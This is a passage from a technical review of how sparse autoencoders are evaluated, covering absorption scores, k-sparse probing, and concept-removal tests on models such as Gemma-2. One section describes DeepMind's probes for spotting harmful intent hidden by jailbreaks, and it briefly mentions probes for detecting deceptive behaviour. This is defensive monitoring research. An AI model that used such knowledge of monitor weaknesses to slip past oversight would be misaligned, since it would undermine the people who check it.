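$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

When a letter has more than 200 missed words, the researchers estimate the number of absorbed ones from a random sample of 200.

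The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and report that a splitting threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 or an ablation margin between 0.5 and 3.0 would work just as well. A positive result is convincing because of the ablation margin, since the cosine threshold does little on its own. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.02, so a latent can pass the 0.025 threshold almost by chance. The researchers use the cosine threshold mainly to skip unnecessary ablations, and most of the absorbing latents they found scored between 0.05 and 0.15.

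They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. Raising L0 reduces absorption but also produces the low-precision letter latents described above. They conclude that adjusting width and sparsity is unlikely to solve the problem.

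The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, attention has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ablating a latent at the word then has no effect on the answer, whether or not that latent had absorbed the letter. A score of zero in these later layers would not show that absorption is absent, so the reported results cover only layers 0 to 17.

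In the earlier layers, the metric probably undercounts absorption. It requires one dominant absorbing latent, so it misses words for which two latents share the letter's direction. It also requires every main latent to be inactive, so it would miss the toy case in which the parent's latent still fired at 0.22. The researchers accepted these gaps because they wanted firm proof that absorption happens in real SAEs. A benchmark that ranks SAEs also needs to count cases where the main latents fire weakly, because otherwise a design could improve its score just by making those latents fire weakly where they used to be off.

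### Scoring partial absorption

Karvonen and colleagues addressed both gaps in SAEBench by replacing ablation with projection. Let $p$ be the probe direction for a letter, $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$, both of length 1, and $a_i$ the latent's activation. Then $a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$ is the amount of the letter's direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. For each word, the benchmark sums these amounts separately for the main latents and for the absorbing latents:

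$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p), \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

A word receives this score if the probe classifies it correctly and $M$ is smaller than $x \cdot p$, the amount of the letter's direction in the original activation. If the main latents supply the full amount, the score is 0. The benchmark averages the score over all words the probe classifies correctly and reports 1 minus the average, so higher numbers are better.

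In the toy case of partial absorption, the parent's latent supplies 0.22 of the parent's direction and the child's latent supplies the other 0.78. The original metric would record no absorption here because the parent's latent is active, while SAEBench's metric gives the input a score of 0.78.

Strict and partial counting can give very different results. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) scored an existing SAE for the language model Mistral-7B both ways. Under partial counting, the average share of a letter supplied by latents other than the main ones was 66.1%. Strict counting includes only words where all the main latents fall below the activity threshold and another latent supplies a substantial part, which happened on 17.0% of words.

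Projection works at every layer and needs no spelling prompt, but it lacks the causal evidence that made the "short" case convincing. It shows which latents contribute the letter's direction to the reconstruction, not whether the model uses that contribution. SAEBench's published settings are also very inclusive. They set no minimum similarity and no limit on the number of absorbing latents, so any active latent outside the main set counts if its direction overlaps with the probe's at all. Dozens of latents are active on every word, and some will overlap by accident. This metric may well overcount absorption, while the original probably undercounts it.

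On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse as they widened their SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though it worsened only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The trend continued up to a million latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A higher L0 reduced absorption, as in the original study. Plain ReLU SAEs did worse than all the newer designs. Gated SAEs recovered more of the language model's performance than P-anneal SAEs but had more absorption.

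### How nested blocks discourage absorption

Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs beat the other designs by 30–40% on absorption and on spurious correlation removal. The toy model suggests why nested blocks might help. Suppose the parent's latent is in the first block, which must reconstruct the input on its own, and the child's latent is in the second. When both features are present, the first block's squared error is 1 if the parent's latent fires and 2 if it stays off, since the block then outputs nothing. Absorption did not increase an ordinary SAE's reconstruction error, but here it raises the first block's error on every input that contains the child.

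This protection doesn't apply when the parent and child latents are in the same block, so the SAE still has an incentive to merge them. Matryoshka SAEs also reconstruct somewhat worse, and they often lose their lead on SAEBench's metrics above an L0 of 200, although few people use SAEs that dense.

Two later studies of GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller language model than Gemma-2-2B, had different results on how much Matryoshka SAEs help. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than TopK SAEs at every L0 from 32 to 80. Dalili and Mahdavi found that a BatchTopK SAE did better on letters than a Matryoshka SAE at an L0 of 120. Matryoshka SAEs therefore do not always do better, at least on GPT-2. The studies used different layers, training texts and levels of sparsity, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

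### Designing autoencoders against absorption

Cao and colleagues tried to rule out absorption more directly. Their Tree SAE arranges latents in layers and assigns each latent below the top a parent from a higher layer. A latent can fire only if its parent is active:

$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if the parent of latent } i \text{ is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the "short" latent were a child of the "starts with S" latent, it could fire only when its parent was on. The upper layers must also reconstruct the activation without the lower ones, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, an algorithm periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents that are active often or reconstruct poorly.

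On GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE had clearly less absorption than TopK. Compared with Matryoshka, it had less absorption at 6,144 latents and about the same at 24,576 (the main width) and 49,152. It also reconstructed better than both, but it had more dead latents, which never fire. The matching pursuit SAE, also designed for hierarchies, had the best reconstruction of all but more absorption than TopK.

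A parent latent can be active whenever its child is and still be unrelated to the child's concept. In one Tree SAE, a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", was active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired, though only weakly. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's decoder direction to align with a probe for the child's concept. By this stricter test, Tree SAEs had many more genuine parent-child pairs than Matryoshka SAEs, even where their absorption scores were similar. An SAE can evidently score well on absorption without organizing its latents into a sensible hierarchy.

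Other researchers have used the absorption score to judge designs with a different aim. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, let latents take negative values, so a single latent can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They tested this design on two layers in each of four language models. Its absorption score was better than TopK's in six of the eight cases, equal in one and worse in one. The worse score was at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where it scored 0.73 and TopK 0.76 (higher is better).

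Most of the gains were 0.02 or 0.03. Scores differed much more between language models, at about 0.5 on Pythia-70M and 0.8 on Qwen3-4B, although the SAEs for the two models also differed in L0. These scores can't be compared with SAEBench's own because Zhu and colleagues apply two conditions that SAEBench's published settings don't include. They count a latent only if its cosine similarity to the probe is at least 0.025, and they require the absorbing latents to supply at least 40% of the letter's direction.

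### From letters to families of concepts

People who use SAEs rarely care about spelling, so a design that reduces absorption on letters is useful mainly if it also reduces it for other concepts. Letters are unusual parent features because each one covers a very large number of words with nothing else in common. "Weekday", by contrast, has seven members that are closely related in meaning, and Engels and colleagues found that their representations lie near a circle.

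Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They took the words from ordinary text rather than from a list. Absorption here means, for example, that a weekday latent is weak or inactive on "Monday" because other latents supply the weekday direction.

Their own design, the subspace-aware SAE, replaces single decoder directions with groups of six. The SAE for GPT-2 had 4,096 groups and activated 20 of them per token, which allowed 120 active numbers, the same as in the SAEs they compared it with. The sparsity limit applies only to the number of active groups, so an active group can combine its six directions freely, and one group can represent a whole circle of weekdays.

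On letters, the subspace-aware SAE had a full absorption rate of 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for BatchTopK, the best of the standard designs. On the ten concept families, its mean absorption was 23.9%, compared with 46.4% for Matryoshka, the best standard design on that test. Someone choosing a standard design by letter scores would therefore have picked BatchTopK, although Matryoshka did better on concept families.

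The difference between the two tests is clearer when the group size changes. Reducing the groups from six directions to two raised mean absorption on letters only from 11.3% to 13.9%, but on families it rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, almost as high as Matryoshka's. Anyone tuning the group size on letters alone could have concluded that it hardly mattered.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. For letters, Dalili and Mahdavi scored single latents in every design, including the individual directions inside the subspace-aware SAE's groups. For families, they scored each of those groups as a whole but still scored single latents in the standard designs. A group of six directions can match a probe direction more easily than one latent can, and a group of two has less of this advantage. The family results therefore reflect both the change in concepts and the change in scoring unit.

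In another experiment, they limited every design to six directions per family. They took either one group of six directions or up to six ordinary latents, chosen for how well they detected the family, and trained a classifier to tell which member was present, such as which weekday. The subspace-aware SAE reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for BatchTopK, the best standard design. This supports the idea that groups keep families together, though it doesn't measure whether a general latent goes missing. The groups were also harder to describe in words. Descriptions of them predicted their activity with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 86.3–88.4% for the standard latents. Reconstruction was also slightly worse.

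Gains on letters therefore partly carry over to these families. The design with the least absorption on letters also had the least on families, but letter scores did not predict the order of the other designs or the effect of group size. The ten families are also lists of words, and the word alone is usually enough to tell whether it belongs. A property such as deception depends on a whole passage, and neither test measures how often a latent for such a property would fail to fire.

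## Finding labelled concepts with a few latents

Researchers mostly use k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only $k$ latents, to test SAEs on properties of whole passages, such as topic, sentiment or a person's profession. The method works for any property with labelled examples because it doesn't need a prompt that makes the model act on the property. For the same reason, a good score doesn't show that the model uses the information in those latents.

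### How the probe works

The SAE produces latent activations for every token, so researchers first reduce each text to one number per latent. SAEBench does this by averaging over the tokens. The procedure then has four steps:

1. For each latent $i$, compute its average $\mu_i^{+}$ over the training texts that have the property and its average $\mu_i^{-}$ over those that don't, and take the size of the difference:

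$$D_i = \left|\mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-}\right|$$

2. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest $D_i$.
3. Train a logistic regression on those $k$ values, ignoring all the other latents.
4. Measure its accuracy on texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

Ranking the latents one by one is a shortcut, because an exact search would have to compare every possible set, and an SAE with 16,000 latents has almost $10^{19}$ sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues tried several selection rules on neurons, and Karvonen and colleagues chose the difference in means for SAEBench because it had done about as well as the more complicated rules.

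An invented example with three latents shows what the procedure rewards. The label is "French", and the training set has four French and four English passages:

| Latent | Values on French passages | Values on English passages | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| B | 6, 7, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 4 |
| C | 20, 0, 16, 4 | 8, 2, 12, 6 | 3 |

With $k = 1$, the procedure keeps latent B. A logistic regression with weight 2 and offset −8 predicts French whenever B exceeds 4, and it classifies all eight passages correctly. It also classifies two new passages correctly, a French one where B is 5 and an English one where B is 3, so the held-out score is perfect.

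But latent B also fires on every English passage, so someone who took its firing as a sign of French would be wrong half the time. The probe succeeds because it can set a threshold that excludes the weaker activations. A high score therefore doesn't show that a latent stays off when the concept is absent, or what else would activate it. A latent that fires on every language except English would also score perfectly on this test set.

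Latent A is the cleanest of the three detectors, but the procedure wouldn't select it until $k = 3$ because its values are small. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, warn that the difference in means can favour a latent with large values over one that separates the classes better. Dividing each difference by the latent's average activation would fix this in our example, giving 2 for A, 1 for B and about 0.35 for C. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't normalise because they used 1,024 latents, and earlier results suggested that normalising matters mainly when $k$ is below 32. But we need small values of $k$ to find out whether a concept has its own latent.

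When $k = 1$, fitting the classifier only sets a threshold on one latent and which side of it counts as positive. A high score then means that this latent tracks the label, at least on the test set. When $k = 16$, the classifier can combine weak clues. It might identify politicians from latents for elections, parliaments, capital cities and formal titles, none of which stands for "politician". A high score then shows that a few latents together contain the information, but there may be no single latent that matches the concept.

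A low score at $k = 1$ can also come from harmless splitting, as with the separate latents for "l" and "L". Chanin tested one SAE with about 65,000 latents on SAEBench's tasks and measured an average accuracy of 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five. Some of that gain may come from reuniting split concepts and some from combining latents that are only loosely related to the concept, but we can't distinguish these from accuracy alone.

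### From neurons to autoencoders

Gurnee and colleagues developed k-sparse probing for neurons and used it to look for more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose neurons because a model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to have a meaning. This doesn't happen to the coordinates of the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to match a concept. In the middle layers, the researchers found neurons that seemed dedicated to broad properties such as "this is Python code". In the early layers, the models represented compound terms such as "social security" through combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated things.

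SAEs are supposed to provide dedicated units for the concepts that neurons mix together. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested this at OpenAI with 61 yes-or-no datasets for properties they expected a good SAE to find, such as sentiment and language. Rather than rank the latents first, they fitted a separate logistic regression to every latent and recorded the lowest loss:

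$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the label (1 or 0) and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a number into a probability. The value $z_i$ is the latent's activation before the TopK step, so a latent could do well on this test even if that step usually set it to zero and it therefore contributed little to the reconstruction.

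The best latents did substantially better than the best residual stream coordinates, and on GPT-4 the scores improved during SAE training even though training did not use the labels. SAEs with more latents generally scored better. Allowing more latents to be active raised scores up to a point and then lowered them. But Gao and colleagues called the metric "quite noisy" and acknowledged that it rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

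SAEBench's version has 35 tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and the main results use $k = 1$. All the SAEs clearly beat a baseline that replaces the latent with a residual stream coordinate and scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. This is a weak baseline, because there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs are a tougher comparison. Karvonen and colleagues also compared SAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The SAEs' lead over PCA grew substantially between $k = 1$ and $k = 5$.

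Scores differed much less among SAEs, staying within a narrow range across designs, widths and levels of sparsity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with one-latent scores between about 0.70 and 0.74 for training budgets that differed at least tenfold. Absorption scores varied far more in the same experiments.

The small differences are hard to interpret. At the largest width, the best one-latent scores came from plain ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200, although this design did worse than all the newer ones on absorption. These dense SAEs may have scored well because their latents fire on many inputs, as latent B did, and the probe can correct for that by raising its threshold.

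A control experiment gives better evidence that the scores reflect something the language model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. An ordinary probe on all the activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, presumably because even a random network passes on information about which words a text contains. The SAEs trained on the random model did about as badly as single residual stream coordinates, or worse, while those trained on the real model did much better. So SAEs don't produce good concept detectors from just any activations, even when the labels are fairly easy to predict from them.

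### SAE probes against ordinary probes

A dense probe, which uses every coordinate of the activations, is a much stronger baseline than a single coordinate. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares dense probes with probes on sparse autoencoder latents across 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks include predicting whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a tweet is happy, whether a headline made the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the datasets share a source and are closely related.

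They reasoned that SAEs that find the concepts a model uses should also help with a practical task where success is hard to fake. Training probes on few or flawed examples looked like a promising choice, because a dense probe can use any direction that happens to fit the training data, while a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should have fewer misleading directions available.

The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the baselines did best, and took the activations at the last token of each text. The five baseline methods were:

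- logistic regression on the activations
- logistic regression on their principal components
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers

The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents. These latents came from SAEs of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents), each at the highest L0 available for its width, because in early tests a high L0 helped and width hardly mattered.

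The researchers scored each probe by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

With so many SAE probes to choose from, one of them could easily beat the baselines on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a comparison they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each probing method is an arrow. They imagine someone who tries every method, keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and only then applies it to the test data. They run this selection with the baselines alone, $B$, and again with the SAE probes $S$ added:

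$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}^{\mathrm{test}}_{B \cup S} - \mathrm{AUC}^{\mathrm{test}}_{B}$$

$\Delta$ is positive when having SAE probes available helped and negative when it hurt. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.95 on the validation data and 0.91 on the test data, while the best baseline scores 0.94 and 0.93. The imagined user picks the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on the test data. Adding several SAE probes gives them more chances to get the highest validation score by luck, which the researchers admit may count against SAEs. But the SAE probes also scored lower on average than logistic regression when the researchers compared them directly.

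With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the selection picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This is the easiest setting for a dense probe, so the researchers went on to four harder ones:

| Condition | What they changed | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No meaningful gain at any size |
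| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels corrupted | Logistic regression against a 128-latent probe | SAE probe worse |
| Shifted data | New kinds of test text for eight tasks | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |

They used direct comparisons for label noise and shifted data because selecting a probe by validation score requires validation data that resemble the test data. In the scarce-data setting, they often selected an SAE probe when there were very few examples. This doesn't show that SAE probes were better, since several methods then had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

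They repeated everything except the shifted data on Llama-3.1-8B, using a different family of SAEs, and again found no overall improvement. Among eight SAE designs trained on Gemma-2-2B, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The eight shifted tasks included harder versions of grammar and entailment tests, translated texts, and questions about historical figures with altered names or with cartoon characters in their place. One training task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, which latent 122774 did with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one at all, which explains the drop.

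They also checked whether the probes had picked up irrelevant latents. For three of the shifted tasks, they asked a language model to rank the top eight latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant. This improved only two of the three probes, by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the change of data had cut their scores. Most of the loss seems to come from the relevant latents, which are narrower than their names suggest.

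### Matching a concept and detecting it

These experiments can test whether some latent corresponds to the concept and whether an SAE is the best tool for detecting it. If a dense probe outscores the SAE, the SAE is not the best tool for that task, but this is much weaker evidence about whether a latent corresponds to the concept.

A dense probe is trained on the label in question and can use every direction in the activations, whereas an SAE's latents are fixed before anyone chooses the label. If a latent scores 0.94 and a dense probe scores 0.99, the probe is the better detector, but the latent may still match the concept well. Conversely, a probe on 128 latents might equal the dense probe even though none of the 128 represents the concept. Karvonen and colleagues keep sparse probing in SAEBench as a diagnostic, though they acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the suite's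 tasks.

To judge correspondence, we need to look at single latents and what they respond to. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for the best latent on each dataset, using an SAE with 131,000 latents:

| Label | AUC of best latent | What the latent seems to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | 0.999 | Living rooms and parlours, mainly in English |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | Basketball teams, players and terms |
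| Historical figure is male | 0.892 | References to women |
| Headline dates from Obama's presidency | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |
| News topic (three separate tasks) | 0.988 to 0.991 | Length of the text |

The basketball latent is probably a real match. The latent for male figures is inversely related to its label, since the probe can predict "male" when the latent is inactive. But a high score can be misleading, as it is for the news topics. The same latent scored about 0.99 on three tasks with different topic labels, so it can't correspond to all three topics. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute its success to differences in length. For such tasks, an SAE's score would reflect the dataset rather than how the SAE represents news.

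Comparisons with neurons bear more directly on correspondence. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently each unit's activations are distributed for different concepts. A unit separates sports from politics well, for example, if its activations for the two hardly overlap. On Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, with five datasets of labelled words and sentences, SAE latents separated the concepts better than the models' own neurons did. This supports the original case for SAEs as an alternative to neurons, and a dense probe's higher accuracy doesn't contradict it.

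### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more consequential failure in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot, even when users tried to disguise it with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's safeguards. They expected a few good latents to capture the essence of harmful intent, and a dense probe to also pick up accidental patterns. They therefore expected the SAE probe to work better on new kinds of request.

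The probes were trained at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts. The harmful requests came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another, and many prompts had jailbreaks added. Some prompts included harmful text in a harmless task, such as counting its words. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

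The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. No single latent could fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 latents fitted it well and did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

To test whether the problem was choosing too few latents, Smith and colleagues trained another probe on the SAE's full reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Its AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower for new kinds. After the SAEs were trained further on chat data, the gap on new kinds was still 0.039. The SAE had therefore discarded information about harmful intent that mattered mainly for new kinds of prompt, and a better way of selecting latents could not have recovered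 it.

The team concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts needed for this important task, and moved its effort away from basic SAE research. It also cited other negative results, including a study by Apollo Research in which dense probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. The team did not say that SAEs were useless, and it gave several possible explanations for its own result. The SAE might lack important directions, or its latents might represent the relevant concepts badly. It might also have latents for the accidental patterns, in which case making the probe sparse would not favour the real ones.

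Their remaining explanation is that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, so even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it. A dense probe could still separate harmful from harmless prompts by finding a direction that mixes many concepts. Smith and colleagues find it surprising that such a fuzzy mixture would generalise so well. They also point out that a perfect SAE that didn't isolate harmful intent would be little help to people who need to detect it.

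### How much the dense probe's win proves

Defenders of SAEs can object that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. It is unsurprising that a supervised classifier does better when someone already has a label and plenty of examples. An SAE should be more useful for finding things that nobody thought to label. In the DeepMind project, one of the best latents for telling harmless from harmful prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, and the team doubts that it would have noticed this with dense probes alone. The team corrected the data before the main comparison, so the SAE had helped the dense probes generalise.

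Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar case in a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar often conflicted with the labels, and on inspection the latent was often right. For instance, "An example of these substances be tobacco" was labelled grammatical. The researchers took a majority vote of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences, and it differed from 25% of the original labels. On those disputed sentences, the single latent matched the majority vote more often than a 128-latent probe did, and the 128-latent probe did better than the dense probe. This is probably because the two probes had learned some of the labelling errors, whereas the latent was learned without the labels.

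But the same paper weakens this argument. The researchers also found labelling errors among the sentences that the dense probe marked most confidently as ungrammatical. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation showed that text written by AI was more likely to end in a full stop. They could find the same flaw by running a dense probe over other text and looking at the tokens with the highest scores. The SAE's practical advantage was that its latents already had descriptions.

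Results on longer passages also depended on the strength of the baseline. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' share of wins over last-token dense probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the dense probe a comparable ability by letting it learn which tokens to weight most heavily, and selected between single-token and whole-text methods for both kinds of probe. The SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. Gallifant and colleagues had reported better results from using every latent and reducing each to on or off, but this on-off step made the SAE probes worse in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests.

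In the blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team described its results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post. Apparent advantages for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline. However, they acknowledge in their paper that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, which leaves some doubt about what the SAEs' losses to baselines mean.

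Dense probes have limits of their own. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that they can fail on new combinations of features when a model has more features than dimensions. A small example shows why. Put three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

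A linear probe for $f_1$ works perfectly as long as only one feature occurs at a time. The inputs $f_1 + 3f_2$ and $f_1 + 3f_3$ both contain $f_1$, but the point halfway between them, $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$, equals $\tfrac{1}{2}f_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}f_3$ and so can occur without $f_1$. Any linear probe that classifies both inputs as containing $f_1$ must classify their midpoint the same way, so no linear probe can get all three right. A method that finds the smallest set of features that adds up to each input would classify all three correctly.

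The paper therefore recommends sparse coding, which searches for such a set separately for each input. An SAE's encoder has to compute the set in a single pass, and the paper finds that SAEs fail to recover the features where sparse coding succeeds. This is a reason to look for better ways of finding sparse features, but it doesn't change the results of these comparisons, where the dense probes, whatever their limits in principle, generalised better than the SAE probes.

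Synthetic data can rule out the possibility that an SAE scores poorly on a label because the label is not one of the model's features. In SynthSAEBench, researchers create the features themselves, and every label matches a real feature with a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dense probes for the 4,096 most frequent features and reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. The shortfall must therefore come from the SAE.

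## Removing one concept and checking what else breaks

A probe needs only one latent that tracks a concept to detect it. Removing the concept is harder because researchers have to find every latent that carries part of it, and those latents must not carry other information worth keeping. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "she" and "her", another for women's first names and a third for "actress". If we zero only the pronoun latent, a classifier can still use the names to predict that a biography describes a woman. Zeroing all three could prevent that, but may also remove the information that she acts.

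Karvonen and colleagues call these two requirements completeness (a small set of latents holds the whole concept) and isolation (different concepts use different latents). They test both with ablation because other changes to a few key latents can alter a model's behaviour even when many more latents carry the concept. Ablation, which sets latents to zero, removes a concept completely only if no other latent carries it.

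### Deleting latents by hand

Both of SAEBench's removal tests derive from SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They wanted to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong cue, without labelled examples in which the right and wrong cues disagree.

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. A linear classifier was trained on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, but the training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, the classifier's answers matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time.

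To repair it, Marks and colleagues used SAEs at many points in the model and found 67 latents with a large estimated effect on the classifier. For each one, a person read the texts that activated it most and looked at the words it made the model more likely to predict. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession and ablated them.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
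| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

"Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender. A classifier that ignores gender should have a gender accuracy of about 50%. Choosing latents by hand worked as well on average as choosing them with balanced labels, and better for the worst group. The researchers couldn't choose neurons by hand because they could interpret almost none of them.

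But this task may not need an SAE, and much of SHIFT's success may amount to deleting words. The LessWrong post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a simpler repair, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training. A probe on layer 1 then reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with further training. A probe on layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues had used, reached 86.5%. Ablating only the 10 SHIFT latents at the embedding, where the model looks up each token before considering its context, gave 85.6% accuracy.

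The post attributes the problem to the dataset being too easy, not to the method. A comment on the post adds that deleting gendered words requires already knowing about the gender cue, whereas someone reading through latents might discover it. The same comment raises the concern that SHIFT may fail wherever word deletion fails. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the task, comparing a new method with SHIFT on the same biographies.

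### Replacing the person with a formula

Nobody can read through the latents of hundreds of SAEs every time someone proposes a new design. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, therefore turned SHIFT into an automatic test, spurious correlation removal (SCR). For professors and nurses, the version in SAEBench works as follows:

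1. Train a profession classifier on male professors and female nurses only.
2. Train a separate probe to predict gender.
3. Rank the SAE's latents by the size of their attribution score for the gender probe, and select the top $n$.
4. Set those latents to zero, add the SAE's reconstruction error back, and apply the classifier from step 1 without retraining it.
5. Measure how often it gets the profession right on balanced data.

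The attribution score of latent $i$ is

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,(\mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-})$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $w$ is the gender probe's weights, and $\mu_i^{+}$ and $\mu_i^{-}$ are the latent's average activations on texts about women and about men. Because the probe is linear, a latent with activation $z_i$ adds exactly $z_i\,(d_i \cdot w)$ to its output. The attribution score is therefore the latent's contribution to the gap between the probe's average output for women and for men. Writing $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error, the whole gap is

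$$\text{gap} = \sum_i I_i + w \cdot (\bar{e}^{+} - \bar{e}^{-})$$

The last term limits ablation. Step 4 adds the error back, so any gender information that the SAE failed to reconstruct remains, whichever latents the researchers remove.

Attribution can rank latents differently from the difference in means used for sparse probing, as these invented numbers show:

| Latent | $d_i \cdot w$ | Average for women | Average for men | Difference in means | Attribution |
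|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" and "her" | 0.50 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Family life | 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Any person's name | 0.60 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The family latent has the largest difference in means, but its direction barely affects the gender probe. Attribution puts the pronoun latent first.

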